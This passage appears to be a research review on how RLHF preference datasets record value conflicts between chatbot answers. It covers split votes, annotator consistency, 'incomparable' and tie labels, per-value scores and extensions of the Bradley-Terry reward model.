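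This affects how developers compare models. Zhang and colleagues used their 1-to-5 variant to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by a model judge, by how much the answers would divide people. They then read the 50 most divisive. Of these, 21 involved a dispute over complying or refusing, and the judge preferred the complying answer every time. Eight had underspecified tasks. In six of those, one model asked the user to clarify, and the judge preferred the other model's answer in five. A developer who wants a model that is cautious, or that asks before it answers, would see the model's score fall for behaviour that many people prefer. Zhang and colleagues propose removing such prompts from general benchmarks. That would make the scores fairer but also remove the cases most likely to show how a model handles a conflict.

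### Labels that express no stable preference

Disagreement between annotators is informative only if their labels reflect real preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels do not. Researchers who want to preserve disagreement usually assume that each annotator has a preference and that the label captures it. Decades of survey research give reasons to doubt both assumptions. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political question months apart often gave answers that were close to random.

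Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference but answers because the task requires it. A constructed preference is put together on the spot from whichever considerations stand out at the time, so it may change when others do. A measurement artefact comes from carelessness or confusion about the task. Only a genuine preference, the fourth type, is a settled view, though it may be weakly formed.

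A judge torn over the care question, whose label might change from day to day, would probably produce a constructed preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such a label carries some information. They want to separate it from a non-attitude, which carries none, mainly by checking consistency, since a real preference should stay the same when the question is repeated or harmlessly reworded.

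They looked for repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' answers out of 100. They found 44 cases in which one person had scored exactly the same exchange with the same model more than once, at least 15 points apart, and classified them by hand:

- 25 were non-attitudes. One annotator scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
- 14 were constructed preferences. Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive.
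- Four were measurement artefacts, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the prompt.
- One was a genuine but unsettled view, about a chatbot agreeing with a political statement.

Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because the scores differed, so the counts do not show how common each type is among labels in general. They also classified the cases partly by content. They labeled all 18 inconsistencies on generic exchanges as non-attitudes, reasoning that nobody could hold a real preference about a greeting. Only four of the 44 cases concerned value-laden content. Three were constructed preferences and the fourth was the unsettled view. This fits the idea that people waver on such questions for a reason, but four cases are too few to establish it.

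It is also unclear how often PRISM's annotators contradict themselves. In their main results, Ghafouri and colleagues report that scores differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 near-identical pairs (19.9%), but in an appendix they report 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (54.9%) at the same similarity threshold.

In their second dataset, PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They compared seven pairs of similar prompts, using 673 observations from 100 annotators. Three pairs made the same request in different words, and in 16.7% of cases an annotator's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. The wording mattered most for technical requests. For two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5% of ratings differed that much.

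One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and annotators may have seen differences that the researcher didn't. The average ratings for the two reactor prompts differed by 15 points. The version that more people found harmful mentions "ignoring alarms", which may sound more reckless than suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms.

### Removing inconsistent raters from harm labels

Ghafouri and colleagues also report, in both the abstract and the main results, that filtering out the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, they simulate drawing five raters at a time and count a prompt as harmful if most of the five rate it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it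 for 11. They don't give the total number of prompts alongside these counts, so readers can't recompute the 18.6%.

The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Adding more raters of the same mix would therefore leave the average lower than the consistent raters would put it, whereas random error would scatter ratings around the same average and cancel out as raters were added. Age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer could not use them to screen for it in advance.

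But "inconsistent" has an unusual meaning in this analysis. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm. They then compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they would vary across the same number of prompts drawn at random from all those the person rated. The measure therefore does not check whether anyone gave the same prompt the same rating twice.

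Suppose two people rate five prompts about privacy. One gives 95, 100, 95, 100 and 95. The other gives 20, 90, 40, 80 and 10, because only some of the requests seem harmless to her. If their ratings vary equally across the rest of the dataset, the second person looks far less consistent, although she may have read the prompts more carefully. PluriHarms contains such differences between prompts on the same topic. Two similar prompts about pupils' records at the same school received average ratings of 28 and 51.

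The scale may also explain part of the correlation, since a person's ratings can't vary much if they are all close to 100. The 18.6% therefore shows that the choice of raters changes harm labels substantially, but not that the labels from the raters who were filtered out were meaningless. Some of those labels may have come from people who saw more than one side. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

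### Who labels safety data

Safety labels also depend on who gives them. *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, by Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant, analyses safety datasets in which people from varied backgrounds labelled the same items. The paper finds that the labels contradict one another, that existing methods of combining them do not remove the contradictions, and that combining them erases differences between groups defined by more than one trait.

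An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose young women and older men call an answer unsafe, while young men and older women call it safe. If the four groups are equal in size, votes split evenly within each sex and each age group. A developer who checks for differences by sex and then by age will find none, so the disagreement will look like random noise even though each of the four groups is unanimous. Yang and colleagues suggest using measures from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision, to assess how much worse off a method leaves minority groups.

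Consulting experts does not necessarily resolve disagreements. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* compares more than 100 crowd raters with trust and safety specialists on 350 conversations between people and chatbots. The disagreements followed patterns in the conversations' structure, their content and the reasons raters gave, which carelessness alone would be unlikely to produce. But such patterns could also arise if the two groups defined safety differently, even though they might agree about what matters.

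### Auditing the values in a public dataset

Another approach is to label the values that appear in the text, without using the votes. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, drew up seven categories of value from philosophical and related literature. Five researchers used them to label 6,501 texts from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Before this, they practised and then all labelled the same 200 texts, reaching an agreement score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect.

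Information seeking accounted for 37% of the texts, wisdom and knowledge for 31%, wellbeing and peace for 5.9%, and justice and rights for 3.1%. In the care question, the father's safety would fall under wellbeing and peace, and his wish to stay at home under justice and rights, which includes autonomy. These are the two rarest categories and together make up 9% of the sample, which suggests that comparisons like this one are uncommon in hh-rlhf. However, a coder might also file the daughter's question under information seeking, because she wants advice she can act on.

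Obi and colleagues then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on all of hh-rlhf and two other datasets. People checked 500 of its results and judged 84% of them correct. In hh-rlhf, the preferred and rejected answers expressed the values in almost identical proportions. Wisdom and knowledge made up 33.8% of the preferred texts and 33.7% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights made up 1.76% of both. Taken at face value, the annotators' choices did not favour any of these values over another.

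However, the classifier may have been unable to detect such a preference. In hh-rlhf, the two texts in a pair repeat the same conversation and differ only in the last reply. The classifier read at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, and if it read from the beginning, as is usual, it would often have stopped before reaching that reply. Each text also received only one label. An answer that weighs the father's safety against his wish would have to be labeled as either wellbeing or rights, so the audit cannot detect conflict within an answer.

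### Separating noise from informative disagreement

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that before collecting labels, developers should use the type of task to decide how to treat disagreement. They borrow a three-level scale for classifying tasks. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is an error to correct. Identifying what a blurry photograph shows has clear rules but some ambiguous cases. Identifying sexist language requires people to draw on their own beliefs, so disagreement is part of the result and developers should keep it.

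Subjective tasks still contain noise, and Kraus and Kroll recommend reducing it with ordinary survey methods, such as practice rounds, short sessions, attention checks, and a pilot study to test whether clearer instructions remove the disagreement. The pilot is the most useful for finding value conflict. If annotators still disagree on the care question after getting a clearer request and the doctor's report, their disagreement is more likely to come from values.

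They warn against taking this too far. In a study of television violence, UCLA researchers wrote such detailed rules that their coders agreed closely, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The high agreement reflected the rules more than what viewers would recognise as violence.

A case study by Kraus and Kroll shows how hard it is to identify value-laden questions. A technology company had two filters for blocking controversial questions, and they rarely blocked the same ones. Kraus and Kroll took 50 PRISM questions that one filter blocked and the other allowed, and asked people whether each needed a subjective or value-based response, with the options yes, maybe and no. The 80 people who passed attention checks each saw ten questions, so each question received about 16 answers. Agreement was only 0.21,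 where 0 is chance. These questions were borderline by design, so agreement on a random sample would probably be higher. Still, if people can't agree on which questions involve values, a developer can't treat annotators' labels of value conflicts as settled.

Kraus and Kroll then coded the answers as 1, 2 and 3 and averaged them for each question. Most averages were close to "yes", so they recommended the stricter filter. The filter may have been a sensible choice for the company, but averaging discards much of the disagreement they had argued for keeping. An average of 2 could mean that 16 people answered "maybe", or that eight answered "yes" and eight answered "no".

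### What a split vote can show

A split vote is weak evidence of value conflict, because many other things cause splits. Suppose that 10% of comparisons contain a value conflict and that 80% of those produce a split, while 35% of the remaining comparisons split for reasons such as length or an unclear prompt. About 39% of all comparisons would then split, which is close to the rate in MultiPref, but only one in five of those would contain a value conflict, even though conflict makes a split more than twice as likely. The 10%, 80% and 35% are invented, and no study has measured them.

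A unanimous vote is also weak evidence that there was no conflict. If four annotators are so torn that they choose at random, they will all pick the same answer one time in eight. If each is torn but chooses the father's safety 80% of the time, they will be unanimous 41% of the time. Instructions can raise this to nearly 100%, because torn annotators who follow a rule such as OpenAI's, which put helpfulness first, will all give the same label.

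Studies of disagreement can't find these cases because they start from comparisons on which people disagreed. Zhang and colleagues also excluded pairs that every annotator had marked as a tie or a slight preference. This is a reasonable way to remove trivial differences, but an annotator who finds a choice very hard may well mark a slight preference, so some of the excluded pairs could be ones on which everyone was torn.

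Asking annotators the same question twice would help to distinguish disagreement between people from conflict within one person. If ten annotators have firm views on the care question, nearly all should repeat their votes. If each is torn and has a 60% chance of choosing the move each time, only about half will. Torn annotators should still answer easy comparisons consistently, whereas careless ones will waver on those too. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. The method would still miss torn annotators who always resolve their doubt the same way, for instance by choosing whichever answer seems safer.

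## Label formats that mark a trade-off

Split votes are poor evidence of value conflict, so a developer who wants to find conflicts has to ask annotators about them more directly. The label format limits what annotators can report.

The six-to-four vote on the care question could have come from three annotators who firmly preferred answer A, which urges the move, two who firmly preferred answer B, which urges respect for the father's wish, and five who were torn. Forced to choose, three of the torn annotators picked A and two picked B. The table shows the label each format would produce in this case, using the average rating or the most common label where annotators differ.

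| Format | Label on the care question | What it loses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice with a strength scale | A slightly ahead | Whether the difference is small or the choice is hard | One judgement per annotator |
| Tie option | Tie | Whether the answers are equal or the annotators are torn | One judgement |
| Four-way label | Incomparable | Which values conflict | One judgement, plus training |
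| Full distribution of votes | 60% A, 40% B | Whether each voter was firm or torn | Many annotators for every comparison |
| Score or comparison for each value | A better for safety, B better for independence | How much each value matters | One judgement per value |
| Written reason | "A takes his falls seriously, B takes his wishes seriously" | A form that training can use directly | Time to write and to code |

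### Forced choices and ties

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA released with strength ratings. Annotators used a six-step scale with no midpoint, ranging from one response being much better to the other being much better. If they considered two responses tied, they had to slightly prefer the shorter one. An annotator who judged the answers to the care question tied would therefore record only which one was shorter.

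NVIDIA's processing then removes most of the remaining disagreement. Three to five people labelled each comparison, and the team kept the three labels that agreed most. Suppose five annotators rate the care question −2, −1, −1, +1 and +2, where negative numbers favour A. The three closest ratings are −2, −1 and −1, so the released label is "A slightly better" and both ratings that favour B are discarded. The team excluded any comparison whose three closest ratings differed by more than two points, such as one that only three people rated, at −2, −2 and +2. NVIDIA released comparisons whose ratings averaged about zero, such as −1, −1 and +1, but did not train its reward models on them.

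The dataset's agreement score of 0.890, where 1 is perfect, was calculated from the labels left after this filtering, so it is weak evidence of how often the annotators agreed before it. They might never have labeled the care question, because they had to flag and skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice.

The strength ratings are also hard to interpret. In the three subsets that Scale AI managed, ratings cluster around "better". In the multilingual subset, which a different company managed, they cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Either way, "slightly better" can't be used to measure how hard a choice was.

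A tie option spares annotators from inventing a preference, but it doesn't distinguish between options that are equally good and options that are hard to compare because values conflict. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, gave 138 people menus of gift cards and let them select more than one option. Anyone who selected the whole menu could receive one of its options at random, which would leave an indifferent person no worse off. When the menu had two options, people selected both 16% of the time. They took 7.6 seconds on average when they selected both and 5.8 seconds when they selected one. Selecting both may have taken longer because the choice was harder, or only because they had to tick a second box.

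The design assumes that people who select every option are indifferent. A torn person might accept a random draw too, so the experiment cannot distinguish indifference from indecisiveness. A later paper, *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026), combines forced choices with free ones to try to separate the two.

### Adding an "incomparable" label

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) defines a label with four outcomes: the first option is preferred, the second is preferred, the two are equivalent, or they are incomparable because none of these holds. The five torn annotators could accurately choose the fourth outcome. An annotator who misread the prompt could also choose it, because it covers every case the other three do not.

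Drago and colleagues recognise this problem. They distinguish incomparability caused by a conflict between the options from incomparability caused by incomplete data, an ambiguous request or an irrational judge, and they study only the first kind. They also observe that practical systems discard both kinds, as Christiano and colleagues did, and so lose the judgements that show where options conflict.

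An extra option in a label format does not always mark a trade-off. *HelpSteer3-Preference* had one for cases in which neither response was valid, and a single vote for it removed the comparison. In an audit for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), annotators could choose A, B, "Tie" or "Both bad / cannot judge". The last option covers wrong answers, malformed answers and items nobody could judge reliably. The two care answers are both good, so an annotator torn between them would misdescribe them by choosing it.

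A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no language-model preference dataset with an explicit "incomparable" or "depends on values" label. The search was limited, so one may exist.

The nearest substitute is a label that depends on a stated ranking of values. *Geometry of Values* (2026) uses 20 handwritten scenarios, each of which OpenAI's GPT-4o turned into 200 dilemmas, giving 4,000 for every pair of values. Each dilemma has two options, one for each value, and the correct label is the option that serves the value the developer ranked first. The care question would be labeled A under "safety over independence" and B under the reverse ranking.

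This format takes little work to use and shows exactly what the label depends on. But it doesn't cover the daughter's actual question, which comes with no ranking. It also requires dilemmas in which each option matches a single value, and ordinary answers seldom do.

### Recording votes and hesitation

Keeping every vote preserves the 60/40 split but, as the table shows, doesn't distinguish firm voters from torn ones. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) proposes a richer label, in which each annotator gives three numbers that add up to 1: her preference for an answer, her preference against it, and her hesitation.

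Suppose ten annotators score A for support, opposition and hesitation, in that order. If six give 1, 0 and 0 and the other four give 0, 1 and 0, the averages are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If all ten are torn, and each gives 0.36, 0.24 and 0.4, the ratio of average support to average opposition is still 3 to 2. A count of votes could not distinguish the two groups, but the average hesitation score does, because it is 0 in the first and 0.4 in the second.

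An annotator could still hesitate for several reasons, including missing facts. Annotators would also need to agree on what 0.4 means. Two companies had trouble using a six-step scale the same way, which suggests that this would not be easy.

### A separate label for each value

Asking about each value separately lets an annotator say that A is safer and B more respectful without deciding which matters more. The questions have to be about the same pair of answers. In Anthropic's early data, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), workers chose the more helpful response in some conversations and the more harmful one in others. No comparison received both labels, so the data could not show that one response in a pair was more helpful and the other more harmless.

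In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators ranked the same two responses independently for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the paper's main example, response B is more helpful but also more harmful than response A. The labels also mark B as harmful and A as harmless, so they record whether each response is acceptable as well as which is safer.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) describes a dataset built in the same way. Its helpfulness data contain a prompt, the more helpful response and the less helpful one. Its harmlessness data contain a prompt, the safer response, the less safe one, and a sign marking whether each response is harmful. When the two rankings of a pair disagree, the conflict is visible without annotators having to label it.

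The paper reports that using both labels significantly improved safety over a single overall preference. However, the training method also differed (ordinary RLHF for models with one label, Safe RLHF for models with two), so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the labels.

Fixed categories also capture only the conflicts that a developer expected. Both care answers are helpful, and neither is harmful in the way that dangerous instructions are, so the *PKU-SafeRLHF* labels could miss the conflict between them. A developer would have to ask about the father's safety and his independence, and about other values for other prompts.

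*From Weights to Words* (2026) uses a language model to make about 30 pairwise judgements per option for each value, so four values would take about 120 judgements per option. The model judges each pair in both orders, and the researchers discard verdicts that change. For a single value, a changed verdict probably means that the options are close. If a developer applied the same filter to overall comparisons, it would tend to remove those that were hard for the model to decide.

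A developer can also turn the scores for each value into an "incomparable" label, so annotators don't need to understand the term. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2018) describes a family of methods that do this. In a simplified version, one option counts as at least as good as another if it does at least as well on enough criteria and is not far worse on any criterion. Two options are incomparable if neither counts as at least as good as the other.

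Suppose "enough" means one of two criteria and "far worse" means a gap of 5 points or more. In the earlier example, A scores 8 for safety and 2 for independence, and B scores 2 for safety and 8 for independence. Each answer is 6 points worse than the other on one value, so neither passes and they are incomparable. After twenty falls, B's scores drop to 0 for safety and 4 for independence. A now passes because it is only 2 points worse on independence, while B fails because it is 8 points worse on safety. These labels are sensible, but they depend on the 5-point limit. With a limit of 7, both original answers would pass and the label would be "equal".

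People's scores for each value can also imply a different winner from the one they choose directly. Cailloux and Destercke describe an experiment with two plans for a polluted beach. One would clean all of it for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean part of it for $250,000. When people were asked to choose, 48% took the complete clean-up. Others stated what cost would make the two plans equally good, and only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up. The psychologists running the experiment had predicted that people would give the more prominent criterion extra weight when choosing. If safety is the more prominent value in the care question, a forced choice may favour A more than separate scores would.

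### How UltraFeedback's four scores become one label

Separate scores preserve a trade-off only if the developer keeps them. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected 63,967 prompts and four answers to each from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and explained each score. It also wrote a critique of each answer and gave it an overall rating.

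Many developers train on a simplified version of the data, with one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), the answer with the highest overall score becomes "chosen", and a random one of the other three becomes "rejected". *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes the same procedure and reports 61,100 training pairs.

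If the daughter's prompt has four answers, with A scoring slightly above B and two poor answers far behind, A becomes the chosen answer. There is a one-in-three chance that B becomes the rejected one, in which case the data records the value conflict as a plain win for A. Otherwise, A is paired with a poor answer and B is left out. The original four scores would not have shown the conflict either, because none of them measures the father's safety or his independence. A single point for helpfulness could decide whether A or B wins.

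The choice of overall score also matters. Cui and colleagues trained one reward model on the average of the four scores and another on GPT-4's overall rating, adding the same other datasets to both. On a set of human comparisons that neither had trained on, the model trained on averages predicted the preferred answer 65.2% of the time, and the model trained on overall ratings did so 62.0% of the time. They suggest that the four scores are more precise, or that GPT-4 gave them more consistently because it scored all four answers together but gave each answer's overall rating on its own.

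*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) re-scored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs to examine which values the merged labels favour. Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a general-purpose reward model not trained on UltraFeedback, matched 73.0% of the labels. ArmoRM-8B, which combines scores for several attributes, matched 74.6%. ArmoRM's safety score alone matched 45.2%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

The most informative comparison is between ArmoRM's combined score and its safety score, because both come from the same model. One agreed with 373 of the 500 labels and the other with 226, so they must have ranked at least 147 pairs differently. The merged labels therefore favor one way of weighing the answers over another, as *Helpful or Safe?* argues.

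The evidence that the labels sacrifice safety is weaker. With 500 pairs, the margin of error on 45.2% is about 4 points, so the true figure could be close to 50%, which is about what labels that ignored safety would produce. Many random prompts also raise no safety issue, and on those a safety score may reflect style or length. A stronger test would use only prompts where the safer answer is plainly less helpful, and count how often the labels favor the other answer.

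### Written reasons

Annotators can name both sides of a conflict in a written reason, including values the developer never thought to ask about. *HelpSteer3-Preference* required 10 to 50 words with every rating, which shows that reasons can be collected at scale. But NVIDIA asked annotators to justify their choice, so someone who reluctantly picked A would probably write about the father's falls and leave out his wishes.

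It is better to ask which values support each answer. The DailyDilemmas dataset, which *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) uses, lists these for 1,360 everyday dilemmas, with 301 values in total. In one dilemma, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. The dataset links disclosure to honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love, and silence to self, independence and privacy. The researchers infer from a model's choice that it prefers one whole set of values to the other. But a choice to disclose can't show whether honesty or love made the difference, or whether the model nearly chose silence.

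Annotators also can't tell from a recommendation alone which value it serves, so they have to read the argument for it. The experiment in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which studied how people use AI advice, required dilemmas in which either option could be defended from either of two opposing values. In the care question, too, an adviser could defend the move on grounds of independence, arguing that another fall would leave the father bedridden.

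The same project used 200 moral dilemmas with expert notes. In 113 of them, the experts had described the tension in the form "between X and Y". A fixed form like this would make annotators' reasons much easier to sort than free text.

### When "incomparable" becomes an exit

The main practical danger of an "incomparable" button is that tired or unsure annotators will use it to avoid thinking. Even rare misuse would make the label unreliable if real conflicts are also rare. If 5% of comparisons contain a conflict, and annotators mark 80% of those and 5% of the rest as incomparable, fewer than half of the "incomparable" labels would be right.

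The best evidence on how people use such a button comes from an economics paper, *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022). In its experiment, 639 people compared gambles, such as one that paid $14 if a dictionary's word of the day was not a verb and $2 if it was. People could rank either gamble higher, rank the two "exactly the same", or say "I don't know how I rank" them. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from the rankings and used the estimate to choose which gamble to pay out. The estimate left out "I don't know" answers, so people had a reason to use that option when they were unsure and to avoid it otherwise.

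Although 39% of participants chose this option at least once, it made up only about 3% of all answers, and people took longest when they chose it, so they did not treat it as an easy way out. Nearly everyone answered "exactly the same" when comparing a gamble with itself, which suggests that they could tell a tie from an inability to rank. These results are some evidence that most people could use such a label, which Wang doubts, though comparing gambles is much simpler than comparing advice about a parent.

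The way annotators are paid may matter more than their understanding. Nielsen and Rigotti gave people a stake in answering carefully, whereas an annotator paid a fixed sum per comparison earns more by answering quickly, whatever the answer. They also found that 76% of people used the option at least once when the gambles were more complex and ambiguous. Annotators would probably use it more on hard prompts too, and a developer could not tell from the rate alone how much of the increase was legitimate.

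Removing the button also has drawbacks. When the same people had to choose between the same gambles, their choices were much more often circular (for instance, ranking X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X), and 95% reversed at least one strict preference between the two versions of the task. That figure overstates the problem, since one slip in 50 questions counts, but the reversals were concentrated on questions where other people had said they could not rank the options.

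Another approach is to charge annotators for not choosing. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues let some people pay a small cost to defer a choice between real goods. The choices these people did make were generally more consistent than those of people who had to choose every time. A small charge probably deters annotators from deferring out of laziness, but it may also push those in a hurry to name a winner when they are torn.

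Language models that stand in for annotators tend to underuse a "can't decide" option. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a ranking of single items and asked them to compare bundles, with that option available. If someone ranks five items from 1 to 5, her ranking doesn't settle whether she would prefer items 1 and 5 or items 2 and 3. On such pairs, the models chose the bundle with the best single item in at least 80% of responses for every combination of model and type of preference. One model sometimes added up the ranks instead, which favours items 2 and 3 in this example, but the models had been given neither rule.

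### A protocol for checking the label

A developer can make the "incomparable" label more reliable by adding follow-up checks that distinguish torn annotators from tired, uninformed or indifferent ones. The protocol below combines four such checks. Researchers have tried versions of some of them, mostly with gambles and consumer goods, but the full sequence is only a proposal.

First, the annotator names the value each answer serves. For the care question, she might write "between his safety and his independence". If she cannot name anything B does better than A, she probably has no conflict to report. Existing datasets show that people can write short reasons, but they do not show that this step screens out careless labels.

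Next, she receives the facts that seem to be missing, such as the doctor's report, and compares the answers again. If she now picks a winner, she may have hesitated because she lacked information. In a related test, Nielsen and Rigotti told some people the exact probabilities behind the gambles. The same share still used "I don't know", and the rate per comparison fell only slightly, so missing facts explained little of the hesitation. Facts about a father's health could matter far more, but they could also change the trade-off itself. A report of twenty falls would make A the clear winner even if the original choice was hard. The developer should therefore keep both the old label and the new one.

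The third check is the small improvement test, which uses A+, the version of A with the care-home checklist. Having the annotator compare A+ with A as well as with B also helps detect anyone who marks every pair "incomparable".

Economists have run tests similar to this step. Nielsen and Rigotti derive the prediction that a person who cannot rank gamble A against a reference gamble will not prefer the reference to an improved version of A. They report that "don't know" answers largely conform to simple predictions from theory. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), about half of the subjects behaved as if they had incomplete preferences, and the pattern persisted when one of the prizes changed. Applying the test to chatbot answers remains a proposal, and it requires an improvement that annotators notice but that doesn't affect the values in conflict.

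Finally, the annotator later sees the original comparison again, with the answers in the opposite order. She labels it again and says which answer she would pick if she had to. A torn annotator should repeat "incomparable", even if her forced pick changes. This check, too, is untested for an "incomparable" label on chatbot answers.

The expected answers differ as follows.

| Annotator | Values named | After the doctor's report | A+ against A | A+ against B | Later repeat |
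|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torn | One for each answer | Incomparable, unless the facts are one-sided | A+ | Incomparable | Incomparable |
| Indifferent | Possibly the same for both | Equal | A+ | A+ | Equal |
| Short of facts | Possibly one for each | Picks a winner | A+ | Incomparable without the report | Incomparable without the report |
| Tired | Vague or missing | Incomparable | Often incomparable | Incomparable | Erratic |

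For each comparison marked incomparable, the checks take four more comparisons and a short written answer. If annotators mark 3% of 10,000 comparisons as incomparable, checking them all adds 1,200 judgements, or 12%. At a 10% rate, it would add 40%.

If annotators were asked more questions only when they chose "incomparable", they would soon learn to avoid it. The developer should ask the same questions about some ordinary verdicts and pay annotators for the extra time. This would also identify some annotators who were torn but named a winner.

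## Mathematical results on learning from "incomparable" labels

Even reliable "incomparable" labels don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula for reward models, because the formula allows only two outcomes, A wins or B wins. Statisticians added a third outcome, the tie, more than fifty years ago, and some researchers now replace each answer's single score with a range of scores. Neither change makes it possible to distinguish an equal pair from an incomparable one. A model from 2026 can distinguish them, but only under assumptions that few chatbot datasets would meet.

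### Models that allow ties

Two classic models add ties to Bradley-Terry, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set out both. Rao and Kupper (1967) reasoned that a judge may not notice a small difference between two options. They added a threshold, t, that makes her less likely to name a winner when the gap is small. If d is again the gap s(A) − s(B), then:

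P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(t − d))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(t + d))

The tie gets the remaining probability.

Davidson (1970) wanted to keep a property of Bradley-Terry that this version loses, namely that the odds of A winning rather than B winning are always e^d, however common ties are. He also made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, which is the square root of their product. The result is:

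P(tie) = 2ν / (e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2) + 2ν)

Here ν sets how common ties are. For the chance that A wins, e^(d/2) replaces 2ν on the top line.

Chen and colleagues choose t and ν so that evenly matched options tie half the time, and train language models with a DPO loss based on each formula. With those settings, a score gap of 3 lowers the chance of a tie to 11% in Rao and Kupper's model and 30% in Davidson's.

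Both models depend only on d, and a tie label pulls d towards zero in both. If an annotator is torn over the care question and the developer records her verdict as a tie, the reward model is trained to score urging the move and respecting the father's wish as equally good.

A single small improvement may not expose this mistake. Suppose judges prefer A+ to A but cannot rank either against B. In Davidson's model with ν = 1, the most likely label is a tie for score gaps up to about 1.39 and a win for larger gaps. Scores of −1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for A+ therefore fit all three judgments. These scores imply that B is slightly better than A and slightly worse than A+, and that the judges missed both differences.

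Improving B as well can rule this explanation out. Suppose judges also prefer B+ to B but cannot rank B+ and A. If A+ scores far enough above A to beat it, but not far enough above B, then B must score higher than A. By the same reasoning, if B+ beats B but not A, then A must score higher than B. No single scores can satisfy both conditions, whatever the threshold. A developer who runs the small improvement test should therefore improve each answer in turn.

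Measures of a model's uncertainty have a similar weakness. Entropy, for instance, is highest when a model gives every option the same probability. Wang points out that entropy can be high because the model is uncertain or because the options are equal, so high entropy does not identify a hard choice.

### Reward models that predict a spread

Another approach is to give each answer a distribution of possible scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) propose this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for cases with "hidden context", meaning information that affected the annotators' judgements but that the reward model never receives, such as who the annotator was or which criterion she had in mind. The mean-and-spread model that Zhang and colleagues tested on divided votes also predicts a distribution for each answer.

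Like that model, theirs can reveal disagreement that a single score hides. But a separate distribution for each answer does not show whether the two answers' scores rise and fall together.

Suppose annotators think about safety half the time and independence the other half. Answer A scores 2 when they think about safety and −2 when they think about independence, and answer B does the reverse. A reworded copy of A scores the same as A in both cases. All three answers have the same distribution of scores, even though A always equals its copy and always conflicts with B.

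A model that draws the two scores independently also gives the wrong result on the small improvement test. If A+ scores half a point more than A in both cases, it should beat A every time and B half the time. The model predicts that A+ wins 75% of the time in both comparisons, because it cannot distinguish A from B.

A model could avoid this error by also learning how the two scores vary together. Zhang and colleagues' adjustment for similar answers is a step in that direction. Even then, we could not tell from the spread alone what caused it, because firm disagreement between people, conflict within each person and missing facts are all forms of hidden context.

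A developer can still use the spread to choose safer answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest risk-averse optimisation, which in its simplest form means avoiding answers that score badly in some contexts. Suppose A scores 4 for safety and −1 for independence, while an answer that sets out both sides scores 1 on each. A has the higher average, but a developer who wants to avoid low scores would choose the other answer. This works whether or not A and B are incomparable, if the distributions are accurate. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when their method can estimate them accurately.

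### A model with four outcomes

Drago and colleagues give each answer a separate score for every value, and use these scores to predict which of their four labels an annotator will choose. They call their formula the multi-objective Bradley-Terry model. For the care question, let x be how much better A is than B on safety, and y how much better it is on independence. Each label then has its own score:

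- A preferred: (x + y) / 2
- B preferred: −(x + y) / 2
- equal: α
- incomparable: γ · |x − y| / √2 + β

To turn these into probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total of all four results.

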